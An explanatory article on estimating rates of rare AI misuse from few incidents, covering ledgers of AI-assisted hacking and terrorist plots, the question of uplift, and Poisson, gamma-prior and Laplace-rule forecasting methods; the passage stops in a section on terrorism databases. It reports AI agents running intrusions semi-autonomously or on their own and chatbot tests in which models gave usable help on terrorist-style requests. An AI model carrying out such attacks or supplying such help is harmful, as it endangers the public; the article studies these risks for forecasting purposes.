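# Forecasting rare AI misuse from a handful of early incidents

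## What counts as an AI misuse incident, and how many have there been?

Forecasting rare AI misuse means estimating how often people will use artificial intelligence to do serious harm when there are few or no past cases to learn from. These harms range from a bombing planned with a chatbot to a break-in at a company where the attacker left most of the work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. The forecasting methods are much older than AI. Engineers use them for dam failures and insurers use them for severe earthquakes, because the events that matter most in those fields also have the shortest records.

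Some decisions depend on such an estimate and cannot wait for a longer record. Developers have to choose which dangers to test for before they release a model, and police forces have to choose how many investigators to put on chatbot logs. They have little agreed evidence to guide them. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none of them treats terrorism as a separate risk area. Heath attributes the wider neglect partly to a dispute over how much terrorists' use of AI matters. Under a proposed American law, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, Congress would receive an assessment every year for six years from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The first would have to be based on a few dozen cases of violence. Overestimating the risk draws money and attention away from ordinary attacks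 with knives, guns and vehicles, but a new danger goes unwatched if the estimate is too low.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

A misuse incident is a recorded event in which a person deliberately used an AI system to cause or attempt harm. This includes foiled plots and failed break-ins, but not damage that nobody asked an AI agent to do, or misuse that nobody noticed, recognised or published.

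A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of time, or of AI use, over which incidents could have occurred and been counted. Dividing the count by the exposure gives an estimate of the rate (λ), the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. For example, *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the yearly terrorism report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, lists 45 attacks in 2025. The exposure is one year in the Union, so the estimated rate is 45 attacks a year, or about one for every ten million of its roughly 450 million inhabitants. A forecast of related events, such as attacks in 2027 in which the attacker consults a chatbot, can start from that figure as a base rate, which is how often comparable events have occurred per unit of exposure.

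The choice of exposure, such as calendar years or users, matters for AI. If the number of people who use chatbots doubles in a year, and each is as likely as before to plan an attack with one, incidents per year double while incidents per user stay the same. To forecast next year's incidents, a forecaster has to predict how AI use will grow, whether the rate is per year or per user.

A forecaster's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible incident rates before taking any incidents into account. Suppose an analyst is thinking about a new type of attack that has never happened, and allows only two possible rates, a slow one with a 10 percent chance of an incident in any given year and a fast one with a 50 percent chance. Her prior, based on older kinds of attack, is 80 percent for the slow rate and 20 percent for the fast one. Her forecast for the coming year is 0.8 × 10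 plus 0.2 × 50, or 18 percent.

Then an incident occurs. The slow rate had a 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 chance of being true and producing an incident that year, and the fast rate had a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 chance. The probability of the fast rate is now 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56 percent. These revised probabilities are her posterior, and her forecast of an incident the following year rises to 32 percent. If no incident had occurred, the probability of the fast rate would have dropped to 12 percent.

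One event nearly doubled the forecast, but only because the analyst counted it as an incident. With AI misuse, people often argue about whether an event should count.

### The record of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, keeps a public list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, of cyberattacks since January 2023 in which published reports state or credibly suspect that the attacker used AI. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The 2026 count covers only 321 days, and the same pace over a full year would give about 201, compared with 80 in 2025. Some of the growth may come from more reporting rather than more attacks, and the latest months are probably missing cases that will surface later. Miessler warns that his totals include only the incidents people noticed and reported.

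He grades each entry by the strength of its evidence. An entry is confirmed when the victim, a government, the AI model's provider or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence for it, such as the provider's logs or recovered prompts. There are 146 confirmed entries, so a forecaster who counts only these would use about half the list. Another 110 are strong, meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces in the attack, such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are suspected because the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim.

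The grade concerns only whether the attacker used AI. Miessler also records how much of the attack the AI ran, and filtering on this shortens the list much more than filtering on the grade. The AI assisted a human in 197 entries, ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67, and ran it on its own in 25, which is under 9 percent of the total. AI ran the attack at least semi-autonomously in none of the 27 entries for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026.

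| What one counts in *AI Hacking Incidents*, January 2023 to 17 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI use stated or credibly suspected | 289 |
| Confirmed or strong evidence | 256 |
| Confirmed evidence only | 146 |
| AI ran the attack, alone or semi-autonomously | 92 |
| Two or more independent publishers | 57 |
| AI ran the attack on its own | 25 |

The ledger yields 289 incidents, but 25 or fewer if we count only attacks that AI ran on its own and that have confirmed evidence.

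The count also depends on what one entry represents. Miessler makes one entry per operation, however many victims it had. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, which is one incident by Miessler's rule. That count suits someone asking how many people have taken up AI hacking, but an insurer who pays out per breached company would need to count the victims. A single disclosure can also add several entries. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked hacking groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed together on one day in February, and without that disclosure the year's total would have been 22.

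The ledger also includes many incidents that most people would not call hacking, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice in 2023, a deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup, and a romance scam that used AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt. Some entries are failed attempts, such as one that used a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive. All of these fit the definition of a misuse incident, but they make 289 a badly misleading base for a forecast of network break-ins.

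Of the ledger's entries, 201 rest on a single independent publisher and 31 are known only through an incident database. The totals also change. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) announced the ledger on 18 November with 286 entries, three fewer than the site showed for the day before. A difference of three matters little in a total this size, but it could double or empty a class that has only two or three entries.

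### The record of plots and attacks

Physical violence is such a class, or close to it. Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists' use of the internet. In the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he wrote that the organisation's tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and Hadley links them to more than 70 deaths. He adds that arrests and prosecutions lag well behind the conduct.

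That count covers more than the organisation's name suggests. According to its announcement, carried in the news service of Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, the count includes public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, so a school shooter with no political cause can be in it. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, use a narrower database of 2025 plots and attacks in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for operational planning. They call the rise that year notable and report that plotters used AI to learn, to make pictures of the attacks they had in mind and to refine their plans in conversation.

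The word "used" can cover very different kinds of AI involvement in an attack. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. The man whom American authorities suspect of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had asked ChatGPT for images of burning cities and about legal responsibility for a fire. After a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the province said it would sue OpenAI for failing to report the 18-year-old attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. In DW's account, the chatbot helped with a text, with pictures and perhaps with a state of mind, so a strict count of attacks planned with AI might exclude all three cases.

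A loose reading of "incident" would raise the count. DW also reports on Cambridge University interviews in which members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described using several chatbots in planning attacks. Its offshoot and rival ISWAP, the Islamic State's West African branch, raised its attacks from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. If an analyst counted every attack by a group with chatbot users as AI-assisted, ISWAP alone could add 92 incidents in one year and raise Hadley's death toll more than sixfold, but the figures don't link the increase in attacks to AI. Interviews can show how a group generally uses AI, but counting an attack as an AI misuse incident requires evidence of what AI did in that attack.

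Including propaganda would raise the count further. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism scholar at the Royal Military College of Canada, writes in the April 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel that work on current misuse deals mostly with propaganda, and one of the studies he reviews examined more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist content. Counts of plots reasonably exclude this material, because a poster and a bombing are too different to add together. Veilleux-Lepage's own subject, violence motivated by grievances about AI, also falls outside the definition. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and somebody fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. AI was apparently the grievance in both cases, but that does not make either attack a misuse of AI.

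Tests of chatbots are not incidents either, though news reports often present them together. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist use, and DW reports that 32 percent of them produced usable information. The test measures how readily models help. Estimating the number of attacks would also require knowing how many people ask with violent intent and how many of those go on to act.

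Another way to count incidents is to use a general database of AI harm. MIT runs one in which a language model classifies reports submitted to the AI Incident Database, and users can filter for malicious actors and by severity. This is convenient for a first look, but the counts depend on which cases people submit and how the model classifies them.

No AI-assisted attack appears to have killed a hundred or more people, since an organisation with such a case on file would hardly report "more than 70" deaths across all its cases. A few attacks may qualify at a threshold of ten deaths, depending on what counts as use of AI. One is a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, which killed more than ten people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators reportedly say that the main accused consulted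 YouTube and ChatGPT about making a weapon. However, the passage it quotes concerns a different weapon from the car bomb that went off. Another candidate is the attack in New Orleans.

### Use and causation

On 1 January 2025, a man inspired by the Islamic State drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people and wounding dozens. The same day, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person to die, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The two events came up in the same discussions of AI and terrorism, although AI played very different roles in them.

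The New Orleans attacker had smart glasses with AI features, which he used for reconnaissance, according to Broekaert and Clarke's essay for the Hudson Institute. A Middle East Media Research Institute report on terrorists' use of AI, summarised in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), lists the attack as one of three high-profile incidents. But the FBI describes the reconnaissance as filming the area, which any camera can do. If the record includes the attack, it adds 14 deaths, equal to a fifth of a total of 70. If the record includes only cases in which someone asked an AI system about an attack, New Orleans is excluded and Las Vegas stays, with one death, the attacker's own. People who agree on every fact of both cases can therefore still disagree widely about how deadly AI misuse has been.

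The Las Vegas attacker clearly used AI, but to know whether it mattered, we have to compare what he did with what he could have done without the chatbot. Specialists call that difference uplift. Under Hadley's definition, a model gives uplift when its answer helps someone do something they couldn't do before, or do it sooner or with less chance of failure. An attacker can use AI at every stage and get no uplift if a search engine would have worked as well.

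Experts disagree about how much uplift AI has given terrorists so far, but they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that terrorist groups have adopted AI relatively slowly and mostly use it to improve things they already did. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a study by the researcher Juelich of how terrorists have used advanced AI to date, reports that any uplift today may be confined to planning attacks and troubleshooting. Hadley thinks the sceptics picture uplift too narrowly, as a single decisive piece of information. He argues that a chatbot that patiently answers follow-up questions and takes the project seriously may gradually help someone make a lot of progress. That is plausible, but it is also the hardest kind of influence to prove from a chat log, because the log shows the encouragement but not what the person would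 have done without it. The logs are often unavailable anyway, because security agencies tend not to release the details, according to DW.

A forecast of attacks that involve AI can differ by a large factor from a forecast of attacks caused by AI. If Europol's figure stayed at 45 attacks a year and one attacker in ten consulted a chatbot, there would be four or five AI-assisted attacks a year. If eight in ten did, there would be 36, an eightfold rise with no increase in total attacks. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that he expects something similar, with many more attacks involving AI in some way but not many more happening because of it. The count of AI-assisted attacks would help a police force estimate how many phones it will have to search for chatbot conversations, but a legislator weighing restrictions on AI models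 needs the number of attacks, or deaths, that would not have happened without AI. The present lists do not measure that.

It is sometimes possible to tell whether a particular attack depended on AI. Miessler's ledger has a confirmed entry from January 2025 for a seller of ready-made ransomware, classified as a case in which AI only assisted a human. But Anthropic, whose Claude model the seller was using, judged that this person could not have built the core of the product without it. If an experienced hacking crew handed a routine intrusion to an AI agent, the ledger would classify it as an attack run by AI, even though the crew could have done it by hand. How much of the work the AI did is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack would have happened without it. What the person could do beforehand is better evidence, but published accounts of violent plots usually omit it.

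## What can zero, one or three incidents say about a rate?

Suppose an analyst, using a strict definition of a misuse incident, finds three cases in the past two years and wants to estimate the chance of at least one more in the coming year. A reasonable first estimate of the rate is 1.5 incidents a year, but it is unreliable because lower or higher rates could plausibly produce the same count. A process that averages one incident a year produces exactly three in two years 18 percent of the time, and one that averages three a year does so 9 percent of the time.

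### The Poisson model

Forecasters usually start with a Poisson process, a model in which incidents occur at a constant average rate λ and no incident makes another more or less likely. Over an exposure T the expected number of incidents is λT, and the chance of exactly n of them is

P(n incidents in T) = (λT)ⁿ × exp(−λT) / n!

Here exp(−λT) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT, and n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. For n = 0 only exp(−λT) remains, which is the chance of a quiet period. The chance of at least one incident in a future period t is therefore

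P(at least one in t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The exponential comes from dividing time into short slices. At 1.5 incidents a year, the chance of an incident on any given day is about 1.5/365, so the chance of a year without one is about (1 − 1.5/365)^365, or 22.2 percent. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−1.5), or 22.3 percent. The analyst's simplest forecast, which puts the observed rate straight into the formula, is therefore a 78 percent chance of at least one incident in a year.

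A rate is the expected number of incidents in a given period, so it can be 1.5 a year, which is too high for a probability. When incidents are rare, the rate nearly equals the probability of at least one incident in that period. A rate of 0.05 a year, for example, gives a 4.9 percent chance of an incident within the year.

Neither of the model's assumptions holds exactly for AI misuse. A well-publicised attack can inspire imitators, one hacking group can attack many times with the same tools, and more people use AI every year. Using a rate per user accounts for that growth, but the rate per user can change too. Clustered incidents give less information about the rate than the same number of independent ones, so the ranges that follow are probably too narrow.

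### The range around a small count

The analyst finds the lowest rate that fits three incidents by lowering the expected count until three or more incidents would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which happens at 0.62. She finds the highest by raising the expected count until three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which happens at 8.77. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* tabulates these limits for small counts. Dividing them by two years gives 0.31 and 4.38 incidents a year. The chance of at least one incident next year could then be anywhere from 27 percent to 99 percent.

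Statisticians call this the exact interval, or the Garwood interval. Particle physicists need it too, because their searches for new phenomena often find only a few events. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compared it with the main alternatives and recommended it. Many physicists instead add and subtract the square root of the count, which would give the analyst 0.63 to 2.37 a year. That range extends only one standard deviation either side of the estimate, so it is narrower than a 95 percent interval. When the count is zero, this method gives an interval of zero width. Porter accepts that as a description of the count, but a reader could easily mistake it for certainty that the rate is zero.

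The exact method gives intervals that are wider than they need to be. Because counts are whole numbers, the lowest upper limit it can produce is 3.69, for a count of zero, so it cannot set the upper limit too low when the true expected count is below 3.69. McMaster University shows that, for reasons like this, the method's real success rate is always above 95 percent. An approximate method on the same page has a success rate that is sometimes above and sometimes below 95 percent. It puts the bottom of the analyst's interval at 0.51 a year instead of 0.31, which raises her lowest forecast from 27 to 40 percent.

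The 95 percent means that if many analysts applied the method to many sets of incidents, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. It doesn't follow that this analyst should be 95 percent sure about her own interval. Porter separates describing a measurement from stating a belief about the underlying quantity, and he argues that stating a belief requires a prior, on which two people may disagree. A physicist who publishes a count for others to interpret can reasonably stop at describing the measurement. But a forecast for next year is a statement of belief, so the analyst has to go beyond the interval.

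When the count is zero, the lowest possible rate is zero and only the upper limit is of interest. The chance of a quiet period T is exp(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. The upper 95 percent limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T. This is the rule of three, which doctors have used for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. In their version the limit is 3/n, where n is the number of patients, and it works for n above 30. Four years without an incident give an upper limit of 0.75 a year, or a 53 percent chance of an incident next year. (The table's 3.69 is higher than 3 because the exact interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end instead of 5 percent at one.)

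### Adding a prior

The analyst who considered only a slow rate and a fast rate could update her prior with a few multiplications. An analyst who allows every possible rate can do it almost as easily if she uses a gamma prior. This gives each rate a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

where a is the shape and b the exposure. If she then observes S incidents in time T, the Poisson formula makes the chance of that observation proportional to λ^S × exp(−λT). She multiplies the two expressions and adds the exponents:

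λ^(a+S−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *S* and exposure *b* + *T*. Its average is (*a* + *S*)/(*b* + *T*), so the prior has the same effect as adding *a* incidents in *b* years to the real record.

To forecast, she averages the chance of a quiet period, exp(−λt), over the posterior. Multiplying by exp(−λt) just adds t to the exposure. The total weight of a gamma distribution with exposure B and shape k is proportional to 1/B^k, so the average is the ratio of two such totals:

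P(none in the next t) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a+S)

A forecaster who wants to add no information of her own sets b to zero and chooses only a, for which statisticians have proposed several values.

With a = 0, the weight of each rate is proportional to 1/λ. This scale-invariant prior gives rates between 0.01 and 0.1 a year the same total weight as rates between 1 and 10. The Jeffreys prior, with a = 1/2, gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the rate or the average gap between incidents. With a = 1, every rate has the same weight, however high. The weights in each of these priors add up to infinity, so none is a true probability distribution. Combining the prior with data usually produces one, but the scale-invariant prior with no incidents does not, because infinite weight remains near zero.

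With three incidents in two years and a one-year forecast, the fraction in the formula is 2/3. The scale-invariant prior gives 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 percent, the Jeffreys prior 1 − (2/3)^3.5, or 76 percent, and the flat prior 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80 percent.

The posterior under the scale-invariant prior also averages 1.5 incidents a year, but it gives a 70 percent chance of at least one incident in a year, while plugging 1.5 into the Poisson formula gave 78 percent. The posterior's figure is lower because it accounts for uncertainty about the rate, which always makes a quiet period more likely than it would be if the rate were known to equal its average. For example, suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 a year. The chance of a quiet year is 61 percent at the lower rate and 8 percent at the higher one, which averages to 34 percent, compared with 22 percent for a rate of exactly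 1.5.

Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, tested how much each default prior shifts the rate estimate when there are only one or two events. After a single incident, the chance that the true rate is higher than the observed one is 74 percent under the flat prior, 57 percent under the Jeffreys prior, and about 37 percent under a gamma prior with shape parameter a very close to 0. Kerman proposed a = 1/3 and called it neutral because it puts this chance close to 50 percent for any count above zero.

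Kerman shows that the prior's pull on the estimated rate weakens with more incidents, but not with more exposure alone. After one incident, the flat prior doubles the estimated rate whether the record covers one year or a hundred.

The formula depends only on the sum a + S, so switching from the scale-invariant prior to the flat one has the same effect as adding one incident to the record. Whether to count a single disputed case, such as the New Orleans attacker's smart glasses, therefore matters as much to the analyst's forecast as which of these priors she chooses. If she dropped one of her three cases, the scale-invariant forecast would fall from 70 to 56 percent.

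### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

Forecasters often use a much older method, Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to repeated trials that each either produce an event or don't. After S events in N trials, the rule gives the chance of an event on the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2), as if the record contained one extra event and one extra non-event. It assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the trials began.

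Incidents spread over time don't come in trials, so the forecaster has to choose a period to count as one. Suppose there were three incidents in two years. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives (3 + 1)/(2 + 2), or a 100 percent chance of an incident in the next year. If each month is a trial and the incidents fell in different months, the rule gives 81 percent.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, who want to estimate the chance of an earthquake in the next decade in a region that has had none for ten years. Ada applies Laplace's rule to the past decade as one trial and gets 1/3. Byron applies it to ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48 percent. They disagree because their priors differ. Ada began with a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade. Byron began with a 1/2 chance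 of a quiet first year, a 2/3 chance of a quiet second year if the first was quiet, and so on, which gives a 1/11 chance of a quiet decade. Dividing the same period into smaller units assumes a higher chance of an earthquake in that period before any data are seen.

Sevilla and Erdil repair this by letting the unit shrink towards zero. If the decade has n equal slices, the chance of a quiet next decade is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which approaches 1/2. In general, with no incidents in T, the chance of none in the next t approaches 1/(1 + t/T). With S incidents the time-invariant rule is

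P(none in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

This is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 0, so it gives the analyst the same 80 percent as the flat prior. It depends only on the ratio of t to T, which doesn't change when she switches from years to months.

That repair does not determine which prior is right. Sevilla and Erdil first derive the scale-invariant prior by requiring the prior to stay the same when the unit changes. But every gamma prior with b = 0, including the Jeffreys prior and Kerman's, yields forecasts that depend only on t/T, so that property does not single out a = 1. They choose a = 1 because the scale-invariant prior breaks down at zero incidents, and two other ways of handling that case, one of them the shrinking unit, both lead to the formula with one virtual incident. If forecasters added the virtual incident only at zero, the first real incident would leave their forecast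 unchanged, so Sevilla and Erdil add it at every count. They accept that this makes the rule aggressive, but say it is no more so than Laplace's original.

Sevilla and Erdil also warn about when the observation period starts. Suppose nobody kept a record of some kind of attack until the first one happened, and the analyst measures her two years from that day. Her record was bound to begin with an incident, so that incident is evidence that such attacks are possible but not of how often they happen. They advise leaving it out, which reduces the exponent from S + 1 to S and her forecast from 80 to 70 percent. Miessler's ledger of hacking incidents needs no such correction because it starts at a fixed date, January 2023. But a count of AI-assisted bombings that starts with the Las Vegas explosion on 1 January 2025 should exclude that explosion.

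Dropping the first incident lowers the forecast and adding a virtual one raises it, so it is easy to make a mistake. Sevilla and Erdil try their method on Chile, which had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They start the clock at the 2010 earthquake, leave that earthquake out of the count, and use the scale-invariant prior with no virtual incident. This gives a 62 percent chance of another such earthquake in the seven and a half years to 2030. The formula in their summary table, which includes the virtual incident, gives 77 percent for the same data.

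The table below applies each method to the analyst's example and to two shorter records. Every figure is the chance of at least one incident in the next year, with time counted from a fixed date.

| Method | None in 4 years | One in 4 years | Three in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate plugged in | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Scale-invariant prior (a = 0) | undefined | 20% | 70% |
| Kerman's neutral prior (a = 1/3) | 7% | 26% | 74% |
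| Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2) | 11% | 28% | 76% |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule (a = 1) | 20% | 36% | 80% |
| Range from the exact 95% interval | 0% to 60% | 0.6% to 75% | 27% to 99% |

With three incidents, the choice of prior changes the forecast by ten points, much less than the width of the exact interval. With one incident, the highest forecast across priors is nearly twice the lowest. With none, the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior.

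### No incidents in four years

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the four years since, no attack planned with AI help appears to have killed a hundred or more people. The time-invariant rule gives a 20 percent chance of such an attack in the coming year, and there are good reasons to think this is far too high.

After four quiet years, the rule's forecast is above zero only because the rule adds a virtual incident. The forecast is the same as the scale-invariant prior would give after one real massacre. The rule would also give 20 percent for any other event that has not happened in those four years, however far-fetched. If an analyst divided the world into ten regions and applied the rule to each, she would get 20 percent for every region and, treating them as independent, 89 percent for the world. The rule gives only 20 percent when applied directly to the world,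 which has had the same four quiet years. The forecast therefore still depends on how finely the analyst divides events, even though the time-invariant rule removes the dependence on how finely she divides time.

Short records make the problem worse. If a developer releases a new model and one month passes without a serious incident, the rule gives a 92 percent chance of one in the following twelve months. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when the forecaster has reason to expect a long wait.

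Laplace's rule and its time-invariant version also imply that any kind of incident will eventually happen. The chance that a record with no incidents in T years stays clear for another t years is T/(T + t), which approaches zero as t grows. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses the old puzzle that, under Laplace's rule, no amount of uniform experience gives any probability to the claim that a pattern will hold forever. Some kinds of AI misuse may never happen, because the attack is too difficult or nobody wants to carry it out. If the analyst thinks there is only an even chance that an attack is possible at all, her 20 percent forecast should become 10 percent.

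Other default priors have the same problem. Some statisticians use a gamma prior with both numbers close to zero, such as 0.01, believing that it adds almost nothing. After four quiet years, it gives a 0.2 percent chance of an incident in the next year, about a hundredth of the time-invariant rule's answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same problem with proportions. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, and none had a serious reaction. Depending on which standard "noninformative" prior they chose, the upper 95 percent limit on the risk could be 1.8 percent or as close to zero as they liked. They concluded that such priors aren't really noninformative when the count is zero.

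Their remedy was to use what doctors already knew about the old contrast agent, which caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. They built a prior with that average and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 percent. After the 167 cases without a serious reaction, they estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022 percent. An analyst can do the same for AI misuse with a prior built from past attacks. Suppose she has grounds to expect one attack of the relevant kind in fifty years, and so uses a prior with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 50 years. Four years without an attack raise the exposure to 54, and her forecast for next year is 1/55, or 1.8 percent, instead of 20 percent. That forecast depends far more on the choice of fifty years than on the four years without an attack.

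The rule of three should not be used as a cautious estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat it as a worst case and point out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. They suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n trials without an event, which is meant to keep the largest expected error small. For a hospital with no preventable sepsis deaths among 50 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 percent, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8 percent. For four years without an incident, dividing the same two-fifths of an incident by four would give 0.1 a year, close to the Jeffreys prior's estimate.

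A high estimate can also be the less cautious one. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the question when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and using that limit made the probability that Casey was ill less than 2 percent. A prior based on experts' advice gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and raised the probability to 5.3 percent, so the "conservative" limit had made the positive test look less serious. A developer who overstated how often its misuse detector flags innocent users would likewise take real warnings too lightly.

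Some people doubt that an event with no precedent has a probability. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, summarises a talk by Alon Orlitsky, an engineering professor at the University of California, San Diego. Orlitsky cited an exchange in which the computer scientists Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf could agree only that the yearly risk of nuclear war was too high. He argued that mathematics cannot give the probability of a single yes-or-no event like this. Rare events spread over many possible places are different. He and his students used a formula from wartime codebreaking and a database of more than 50,000 incidents to predict attacks across some 12,000 cities, and the predictions tracked the actual numbers well.

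Orlitsky is right that four years without a large AI-assisted attack do not determine a probability, as the gap between 0.2 and 20 percent shows, but they do rule out high rates. If such attacks came at three a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be exp(−12), about six in a million. Four years of data are hardly enough to distinguish a rate of one attack in ten years from one in a thousand, so a forecaster needs other evidence to do that.

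### Forecasting several years ahead

Governments usually want a forecast for the next five or ten years. The simplest way to make one is to compound the yearly probability, assuming that each year is independent and has the same chance of an attack. At 20 percent a year, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, leaving an 89 percent chance of at least one attack.

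Compounding a one-year forecast over several years is wrong when the rate is uncertain, because each quiet year is evidence that the rate is low. The analyst in the earlier example gave 80 percent to a slow rate (a 10 percent chance of an incident each year) and 20 percent to a fast one (50 percent). Her forecast for one year was 18 percent, and compounding it over ten years gives 86 percent. The chance of ten quiet years is 35 percent at the slow rate and 0.1 percent at the fast one. Weighting these by 80 and 20 gives a 28 percent chance of ten quiet years, so the right forecast is 72 percent. Almost all of that 28 percent comes from the slow rate, but compounding uses the 18 percent average for every year.

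The gamma formula makes the correction automatically. After four quiet years, the time-invariant rule gives a 1/5 chance of an incident in the next year. Each further quiet year lowers the chance for the following year, to 1/6, then 1/7, and eventually 1/14 for the tenth year. The chance that all ten years are quiet is 4/5 × 5/6 × … × 13/14, which simplifies to 4/14. The chance of at least one incident in ten years is therefore 71 percent, compared with 89 percent from compounding the 1/5 chance.

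Over a century, the gap between a forecast with a fixed rate and one that updates the rate after quiet years can be much wider. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded to people who had turned experts' yearly estimate of about 1 percent into a better than even chance of nuclear war within a hundred years. It compares two models that both start at 5 percent a year. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6 percent if the rate stays fixed and 17 percent if it is updated after quiet years. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war within the century is 76 percent with a fixed rate and 57 percent with updating.

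The error from compounding depends on how much the analyst already knows. With the fifty-year prior from the contrast-agent method, the ten-year forecast is 16 percent and compounding gives 17, because ten more quiet years would barely change her estimate. Compounding goes badly wrong when the horizon is long compared with the record, as it nearly always is for AI misuse.

The mistake also works in reverse. Someone might convert "71 percent over ten years" into a constant yearly chance of 12 percent, when the forecast behind it was 20 percent for the first year. A police force that used the 12 percent to set next year's budget would underestimate the immediate risk by two-fifths. Compounding the 20 percent over ten years would overestimate the risk for the decade.

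All of these calculations assume that the unknown rate stays constant. A quiet decade is less likely if the rate is rising.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of at least one incident but raises the chance of a year with many. For the analyst who has seen three incidents in two years, a rate of exactly 1.5 a year would mean a 6.6 percent chance of four or more incidents next year. Under the scale-invariant prior, which gives the same average rate, the chance is 10 percent, because the true rate may be 3 or 4 a year. An agency that plans around a fixed rate of 1.5 will therefore underestimate the chance of such a year by about a third.

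## What starting rate do past attacks supply, and how far should one incident move it?

The analyst's forecast of 1.8 percent for the coming year came almost entirely from her assumption of one attack in fifty years. Lists of terrorist attacks go back to 1968, so she may be able to count past attacks instead of guessing the rate. She would have to pick a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one she is forecasting, and use its base rate as the average of her prior.

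### What the databases hold

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, runs the largest record of past terrorist attacks, the Global Terrorism Database. It lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an attack must at least be attempted to be included. A bomb that fails to explode counts, but a plot that police break up beforehand does not, and neither does violence by a state. START has no single definition of terrorism, but users can filter the list by the attackers' goals, whether they meant to intimidate a wider audience, and whether they acted outside legitimate warfare.

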